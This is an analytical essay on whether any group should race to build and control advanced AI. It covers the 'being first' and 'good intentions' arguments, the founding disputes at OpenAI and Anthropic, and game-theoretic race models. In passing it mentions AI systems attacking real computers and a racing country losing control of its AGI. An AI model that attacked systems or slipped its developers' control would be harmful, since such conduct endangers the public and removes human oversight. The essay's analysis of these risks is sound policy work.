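# Who should control advanced AI? The case for being first, the case from good intentions, and the historical record

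## What does the argument for being first say?

In its simplest form, the argument for being first is that a group that thinks advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous should build it anyway, because otherwise a worse group would build it sooner. Companies use this argument to explain why they work on a technology they fear, and governments use it to explain why they should not slow those companies down. Some theorists go further and ask whether the winner should stop everyone else from building it.

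In the United States, describing AI development as a race has become close to official. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire the technology. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that recommendation along with President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins, and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. In their view, however, China does not yet appear determined to race to the most powerful systems.

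### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. People disagree about what counts as AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that many expect it within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses it to mean a model smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

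Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. It could turn an initial lead of a few months into a very large one.

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. California's SB 53 (2025), in the AGORA archive, defines one as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations.

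Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to be less cautious because each fears that another will get ahead. This can happen even when none of them is reckless. In an *Indian Express* column about a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, Sharma and Monalisa describe how a company can see the danger of moving fast, conclude that it cannot slow down because a competitor will not, and still consider itself the responsible one.

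Concentrated control means that one person, company, state or small coalition decides how the most capable AI is built and used, and others cannot overrule it. Large undertakings have so far needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with a sufficiently capable AI workforce would need to employ and persuade far fewer. Such control could be temporary. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases in which the arrangement entrenches itself, so that most people lose power and can no longer contest or reverse the loss.

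### The argument in numbered steps

Written out, with "we" standing for whichever group is speaking, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. Whoever is first, or leads, will have great influence over what follows.
3. We would use that influence better than our rivals would.
4. Our taking part does not add more danger than it removes.
5. Therefore we should try to lead.

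Some people then add a further step:

6. Once in the lead, we should restrain the others.

Hardly anyone states all four premises at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, gives a typical short version: if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. The quoted words are premise 1, and the contrast with less careful developers is premise 3. Premises 2 and 4 are implicit in the word "better". The company calls its position a "calculated bet", which is fair, since any of the four premises could be false.

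The phrase "whatever we do" in premise 1 means that the rival would not stop even if we stopped, tried to persuade it, offered to pay it, or proposed a treaty. If any of these would work, a group could accept that its rivals are building advanced AI today and still have a better option than trying to outrun them.

### Two appeals in one argument

Premises 1, 2 and 4 concern being first. They cover whether the contest will go on without us, what the prize is, and how our entry affects the danger. Premise 3 belongs instead to the appeal to good intentions, the argument that a group may hold exceptional power because it will use that power for everyone's benefit.

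An American company and a Chinese one can both be right about premises 1 and 2, which concern the contest, but they cannot both be right that each would use the influence better than the other. Taken alone, premises 1 and 2 therefore give every competitor a reason to race, but they give an outsider no reason to hope that one side wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) divide the argument in a similar way in *Against racing to AGI*. Although they are critics of racing, they reconstruct the case for it with some care and find that it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would allow its holder to dominate them, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. These assumptions all concern national self-interest. They point out that, at least if morality counts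 people everywhere, showing that a country *morally* should race also requires assuming that its victory would be much better for the world, which is premise 3.

Good intentions alone do not establish the conclusion either. If nobody else were going to build a dangerous technology, a well-meaning group would have no protective reason to build it. If leading brought no influence, the leader's character would make little difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list among the supports for racing that AI might cure diseases and make people richer. That is a separate reason for someone to build AI soon, but it gives little reason to prefer one builder over another.

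An example with invented numbers shows how much the premises depend on one another. Suppose a careful group would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led, and a careless rival would have a 20% chance if it led instead.

- If the rival is certain to build the technology, the careful group halves the danger by taking the lead.
- If the rival is only 40% likely to build it when left alone, staying out carries a danger of 8% (40% of 20%) and leading carries 10%. The careful group makes the world less safe by taking part, even though it really is twice as careful.
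- If the rival is certain to build it, but the contest makes everyone hurry and the careful group's own figure rises to 25%, leading is again worse than the 20% that would have come from leaving the rival alone.

The second case fails at premise 1 and the third at premise 4. Nobody lies about their intentions in either case. The calculations are also generous to the argument, because they assume that the careful group wins. That group might instead enter the race, frighten its rival into hurrying, and lose.

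### Four aims that people run together

"We should try to lead" can mean several things, and a person who accepts one of them has not accepted the rest.

The most modest aim is to be at the frontier, with models close to the best that exist, which a developer in third place could achieve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs such models because some safety methods only work on large models, and some of the most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level. It also says that the company generally does not publish its research on raw capability because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

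Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing when its decisions about AI are aimed mainly at reaching AGI before others do. Such an actor has a reason to speed up even when it is already ahead. An actor that only wants to stay near the frontier has no such reason in principle, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that must keep close to the leader has to speed up whenever the leader does.

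Stopping or slowing others is a separate aim, and proposals for it vary widely in how far they go. Amodei proposes to deny authoritarian states the chips and chip-making machines they need, which would delay them by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. The most extreme proposal is to shut down every other project for good by using a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Others reject the race and want a treaty that would stop everyone, including themselves.

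Last, a group may want to govern the result by deciding what the AI is used for, who has access to it and who shares in the gains. A group can want to reach advanced AI safely without wanting to govern it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI, share its chips among members and withhold them from adversaries. But he does not want anyone to have sole control, and he calls for checks on both governments and companies because AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either.

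It also shows how the meaning of "we" can shift in the middle of an argument. Amodei wants common legal rules to handle competition among companies in democratic countries, but he wants democracies to win comfortably against autocracies. Evidence that one political system is better than another may be good evidence for premise 3 when "we" means a coalition of states, and almost no evidence for it when "we" means one company in that coalition.

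### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Premise 1 is a forecast about what many companies and governments will do. Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. Testing this forecast would require evidence about rivals' actual plans, whether inspectors could verify a pause, and how earlier attempts to restrain a technology turned out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the forecast wrongly treats rivals' behavior as fixed, since a country's own racing affects whether its opponent races.

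Premise 1 and step 6 are also somewhat in tension. The more confident a group is that it could restrain everyone else, the less it can insist that nothing will stop the technology. Amodei claims only a delay of a few years, so his version avoids this problem. Supporters of a plan to halt all rivals permanently need to show why only the winner of a race could impose such a halt, and why a group of states could not agree on one beforehand.

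The evidence relevant to premise 2 is technical, economic and military. Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. But three years is a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being at, say, capability level 30 while competitors are at level 15, and that being one level ahead might give very little advantage. A competitor could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre. History is relevant here because the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and historians can study what it gained from being first.

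Premise 2 can also be read more weakly, as a claim about influence rather than domination. Anthropic writes that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. This is much easier to believe, but it justifies much less, because a risk that might be worth taking to keep a tyrant from ruling the world is probably not worth taking for that kind of influence.

Game theory matters most to premise 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's view of the world as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

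| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. A still does better by racing, because holding back and losing to B would give it 0. If the payoff for a joint race fell below 0, A would do better to hold back when B races. They mention that human extinction might well be that bad.

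*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same contest and reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, a catastrophe harms winner and loser alike, so fear of it doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first. A would suffer the catastrophe whether A or B caused it. Which model fits depends on the factual question of whether B becomes safer when A stops pressing it. If so, A gains something by holding back, but not if B is just as dangerous alone.

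Developers who take part know that premise 4 is open to doubt. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to keep research meant to improve safety from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks the version of the argument in which democracies must reach AGI first to build good values into it. It objects that being first does not make a country safe, because a country that strips away its safeguards to win may lose control of the AGI it builds.

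Premise 3 is about the people in the group, both what they intend now and what they will do once their rivals can no longer stop them. Outsiders can partly judge their present intentions from their conduct. The best evidence about their later behavior is indirect, and comes from the record of people who took power for the good of others and from psychological research on how power affects those who hold it. The premise also claims only that the group is better than its rivals, which could be true even if the group is not very good. While the rivals remain, they limit the damage the group can do. Step 6 removes them, so being better than they were is no longer enough.

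Step 6 also raises the question of whether the group would have legitimacy, meaning the right to make binding decisions for others. No forecast or experiment can settle this, because having that right is different from being able to make the decisions, or to make them well. A group might be right about the race and the danger, and sincere about its aims, and still lack legitimacy. Sharma and Monalisa ask the companies already building frontier AI a version of this question, which is who acquires the authority to decide which technological future is worth its downsides.

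## How have AI laboratories used it to explain why they exist?

The founders of several leading AI laboratories started them partly because they distrusted the people running an earlier one. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own laboratory, and two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, later set up rivals to it. Many of the OpenAI founders' early emails became public through a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, and they show the founders making the case to one another for being first.

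### An alternative to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and the founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to the newspaper, the founders had wanted a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI.

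Musk did not trust Google either. He has recalled long arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who he thought did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was arguing from premise 1 to premise 3, with Google as the worse group.

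Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. Altman also wanted the AI to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest future, so he was not proposing that the five rule. But the five would have had to build the technology first and then choose to share it, and Altman did not say how anyone else could overrule or replace them.

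The two men had also discussed a public letter on regulation, but Altman wanted to get the laboratory going before releasing the letter. So the group decided to compete before making its public case for rules, though premise 1 rests on the assumption that such a case would fail.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to spread AI widely so that power over it would not become too concentrated. Within a month they were privately discussing how long to stay open. A correspondent had warned Musk that sharing the science might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the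 meantime.

In February 2016, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. He gave no evidence in the email for his description of DeepMind's philosophy, which is hard to reconcile with its founders' own attempts to limit Google's control.

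### The 2017 negotiation

By 2017, OpenAI needed more than good researchers. Sutskever told Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, that it had to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, as soon as possible, and then increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately produce AGI. In a clear statement of premise 2, he added that with enough funding they had a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

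In the same month, Musk pointed to China as a second rival. He forwarded a news article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a plan to move from a non-profit to a for-profit company and then to a government project, writing two question marks in place of a date for the last stage.

The founders and Musk then spent six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published its record of the talks while Musk was suing it, so the selection is a litigant's own, but it includes his emails at length. His terms were these:

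- He would hold a majority of the shares and would be chief executive.
- He would appoint four directors, and the shareholders who held common stock would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman.
- He would "unequivocally have initial control", though he wrote that this would change quickly.
- The board would grow to 12 or, more probably, 16 members, at which point he would have a quarter of the votes.
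- A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed.

The last of these rules undermines the promise before it, because four directors voting together could block every new appointment and Musk could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. He does not seem to have seen the rule as a trap. He wrote that, in his experience, boards of good, smart people almost never fought over a single vote, and that if everyone they had invited turned against them, they should probably lose.

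On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. Sutskever and Brockman had nearly made their final commitment the day before. They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of damaging the relationship, and that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world because thinking seriously about succeeding had seemed hubristic.

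They and Musk both feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI existed to prevent one, they argued, yet the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control of the AGI. Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They worried that as AGI came closer he would keep his power, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had told them that their ability to resign was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual who left it. They thought it was a bad idea to choose a structure that would let him become a dictator if he wished, since they could design a different one.

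Most of this argument would hold even if Musk were trustworthy. Anyone with four of the seven seats would have had the same opportunity, and their intentions at the time would have been equally weak evidence of what they would do later. Though they didn't use the term, Sutskever and Brockman were rejecting the appeal to good intentions as a basis for governing AGI, even for a partner they badly wanted to keep.

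They also told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully during the talks, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they credited Altman with being a real counterbalance to Musk, because Altman had held firm on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question. They admitted that they had stayed silent partly because of the money they expected to make within two or three years.

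Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. According to Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman.

In January 2018 Musk told his OpenAI co-founders that the organization was on course for certain failure against Google, and he proposed folding it into Tesla. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk left the following month. In 2019 OpenAI, seeing no other way to raise enough money, created a for-profit arm with a limit on investors' returns.

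### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, contending that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI answered that he had wanted a for-profit company himself and had left when he could not control it. The case went to trial in 2026, and more internal documents became public.

Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A laboratory that feared careless newcomers might reason this way, but so might a company protecting its market, and Altman gives no safety reason in the passage. OpenAI's founders had presented openness in 2015 as a way to give power away,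 but here its purpose was partly to keep competitors out.

The case ended because the legal deadline for bringing a claim (the statute of limitations) had passed, so the court did not decide who was right about OpenAI's mission.

### Anthropic's founding case

According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has presented itself as more responsible than the other leading companies since its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* makes a technical case for working on frontier models, and also says that making advanced AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, difficult but achievable, or impossible in practice. In the last case, the founding argument would no longer apply, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety methods do not work and to warn the world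 so that it could prevent dangerous systems from being built.

Amodei (2026) explains the theory behind the company more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from everyone's models, because competitors could adopt its published safety methods and its published risk analyses would help the public oversee the whole industry.

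Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and his main example is hiring. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect from customers and the media.

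Amodei says that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His version changes the support for premise 4. In Altman's 2015 version, the benefit of taking part comes from beating Google, whereas in Amodei's it comes from changing how competitors behave, so Anthropic could finish second and still have made the world safer.

But he also concedes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This brings back much of the pressure that the theory was meant to avoid. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy on balance, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That is evidence of good faith, but much weaker evidence that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, because nobody can observe what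 would have happened otherwise. The hiring example also concerns practices that outsiders can see and rivals can afford to copy, whereas it is harder for a market to reward a company for holding back a model that customers want.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible, as Altman did in 2015. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that the industry must now slow down, and has proposed a three-step plan for doing so. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the company frustrating because a developer can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires, a problem that Amodei's defence does not remove.

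### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk started an AI company, xAI, in March 2023, five years after he left OpenAI. Sutskever voted with the OpenAI directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and left the following year. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make safe superintelligence its only product and to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Both men had been on the email thread about preventing an AGI dictatorship, and both went on to build competitors to OpenAI, which they had set up to prevent one.

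### Altman's ring of power

In April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. In a blog post afterwards, he explained the drama between AI companies by saying that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic and "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over others and corrupts most of those who touch it. PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the ring stood for the all-consuming idea of being the one to control AGI, rather than AGI itself. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his remedy, which was "for no one to have the ring", with the technology shared broadly and democratic systems kept in control.

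Two weeks later he made this company policy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be spread among people, and that OpenAI will resist the first outcome. He wants the key decisions to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI laboratories, and he accepts that no laboratory can secure a good future alone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts this more political tone with the company's 2018 charter, which focused on a future AGI and promised to help a rival that came close to building it safely.

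Altman had already raised the theme of sharing power in 2015, when he wrote to Musk about individual empowerment. He once proposed that five people should settle the hard cases, but he now says that democratic institutions should. However, he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give its users less power to make society more resilient.

OpenAI's record on legislation is a reason to doubt its support for democratic control of AI. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (2026), a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic points out that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. A company can oppose a particular law and still believe in democratic control. But if it regularly opposes the laws that would bind it, it gives up very little by saying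 it supports such control.

The column also describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story rested on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". OpenAI's founders had once said something similar about DeepMind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the memo a caricature that encouraged tribalism when the companies needed to cooperate on safety. Amodei has argued against anyone having sole control.

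### Dissent from inside

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Sharma and Monalisa's column, left Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). He found the company's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

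Coxon's public statement describes the argument for being first as it looked to someone who had worked under it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Coxon also objected that a private company should not be launching such a gamble. He disputed premise 1 as well, because he thought recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers had made an agreement between American laboratories to slow down more achievable. In his view, a developer would need extraordinary confidence that no better course existed to justify rushing the safety work instead.

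Some of his former colleagues agreed with much of this in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what its developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said developers continue because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals and because they have commercial incentives, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). The founding documents discuss rivals much more than commercial incentives. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote.

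Hubinger's admission does not by itself meet the condition in *Core views* for sounding the alarm, because having no solution yet is different from having evidence that none will work. But it shows how hard that condition is to apply. A company that expects to make progress can always regard the problem as difficult but solvable, and its rivals give it a reason to keep going while it finds out.

The companies offered little rebuttal. Neither replied to the Associated Press at first. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic later referred CNN to a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also said the company had always been open about both the enormous benefits and the unprecedented risks. The spokesperson's claim is true,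 but Coxon had not accused the company of hiding them. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks the episode exposed a trap more than hypocrisy, since nobody involved believes they can stop alone.

### More laboratories, and more reasons to hurry

The founders' private emails make it difficult to dismiss their fears as marketing. In them, Musk worried about DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman raised the question of control even though they risked losing their main funder. Their distrust still produced more competitors. Altman saw one laboratory to worry about in 2015, and by 2024 there were five, counting only those in this chain of departures.

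Five laboratories are better than one for preventing a single person from controlling AGI, so OpenAI's founders may have achieved part of what they wanted. But they also feared haste, and each new laboratory gives the others another reason not to slow down. Starting a better laboratory could only help with haste if the others followed its example, which is what Amodei's race to the top is meant to bring about.

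Altman's forecast that nobody could stop AI also became harder to test once he had acted on it. Google might well have kept working towards AGI without competitors. But one of the main obstacles to stopping today is the rivalry between companies whose founders started them partly because they thought stopping was impossible.

On premise 3, these people had better evidence about one another than any outsider has, and they repeatedly declined to rely on each other's intentions. The record is skewed, because colleagues who trust each other seldom resign in public, and each founder may have judged himself too generously. Even so, in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, rather than for a more trustworthy person to take Musk's place.

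## Does trying to be first make the outcome safer?

A group that joins the race to advanced AI can make the outcome safer by winning, but its entry can also add danger by making everyone hurry. Premise 4 is that the group adds no more danger than it removes. The laboratories' founders argued at length about who should win but said much less about the danger their own entry would add.

### When does joining help?

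A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the premise requires. Suppose a rival is sure to win if a careful group stays out of the race, and the chance of a good outcome is *b* if the rival wins and *a* if the careful group wins. If the group enters, it has a chance *q* of winning, but its entry makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d* whoever wins.

- If the group stays out, the chance of a good outcome is *b*.
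- If it enters, the chance is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* − *d*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that entry helps only if *q*(*a* − *b*) > *d*. The group's advantage matters only if it wins, but the hurrying it causes does harm whether it wins or loses.

Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.8, *q* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.02. The group then expects entry to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.03 and lower it by 0.02, a net gain of 0.01. An honest group could reasonably enter on these figures.

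Now suppose three groups make the same calculation and all three enter. If each is as careful as it believes, the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.80 to 0.83. If none is any better than the rival, their entry adds risk without any benefit, and the chance falls to 0.74. To keep the chance at 0.80, they need a real advantage of about 0.067, two-thirds of the 0.1 each claimed. So fairly modest overconfidence is enough to make entry harmful, and people tend to overrate their own fairness.

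The calculation also treats a group's carefulness as fixed. In a race, how careful a group can be without losing its lead depends on how close its rivals are.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which carefulness depends on competition. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
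2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

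The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

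When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-strongest team divided by *e*, also capped at 1.

Setting μ to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

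| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ. Adding teams always increases the risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the risk at low μ but can reduce it at high μ, because with many teams the winner is unlikely to have low capability. For example, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

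Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Whether they are safer knowing everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other settings. When enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer, as in the last two rows.

All the teams in this model have the same motives, and they differ in how careful they are only because of their positions and what they know. If real laboratories behave like this, premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a group that is very careful when it is far ahead may take very little care when a competitor is close behind.

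Entry can also raise the risk by far more than the 0.02 assumed above. With full enmity, μ at 1, and no knowledge of capabilities, the second team to enter raises the risk from zero to 50%, and the third raises it to 67%. The eleventh adds less than one percentage point. On this model, OpenAI's founders, who saw one serious rival in 2015, needed a much stronger justification than a company that joins a crowded field today.

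These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out regulators and agreements, and no team in it can leave the race. Amodei would dispute its assumption that precautions always slow a team down, since his "race to the top" relies on some precautions helping a company to compete.

### The most optimistic group decides

Groups with no enmity can still produce a bad result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that can each do something that would affect everyone. All of them want only the common good, but they have to estimate whether the act would help or harm. If it would be harmful, it will still happen if just one group mistakenly judges it helpful and goes ahead.

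Suppose there are five groups, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the act safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. In general, with *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of error, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if no group is biased and their average estimate is quite accurate, because the most optimistic group decides whether the act goes ahead.

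One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each group become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They call this the principle of conformity. Groups can do this by sharing their evidence, or by each asking what the act would be worth if all the others had considered it and declined. In one example, the true value of an act and the error in each group's estimate both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one group is able to act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four,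 at least 1.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent often do good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious objection to the principle as a general rule, but it is weaker for acts that nobody can undo, because a society can benefit from successful gambles only if it survives the failed ones.

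The curse fits the AI race imperfectly. The 41% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 10%. The model also assumes that the value of the act does not depend on who does it. A group that says it is the right one to build AI rejects that assumption, but it can be wrong about itself. The groups that enter will tend to be those that think themselves the most careful, so a group that is alone in thinking it should enter has some reason to doubt its judgement.

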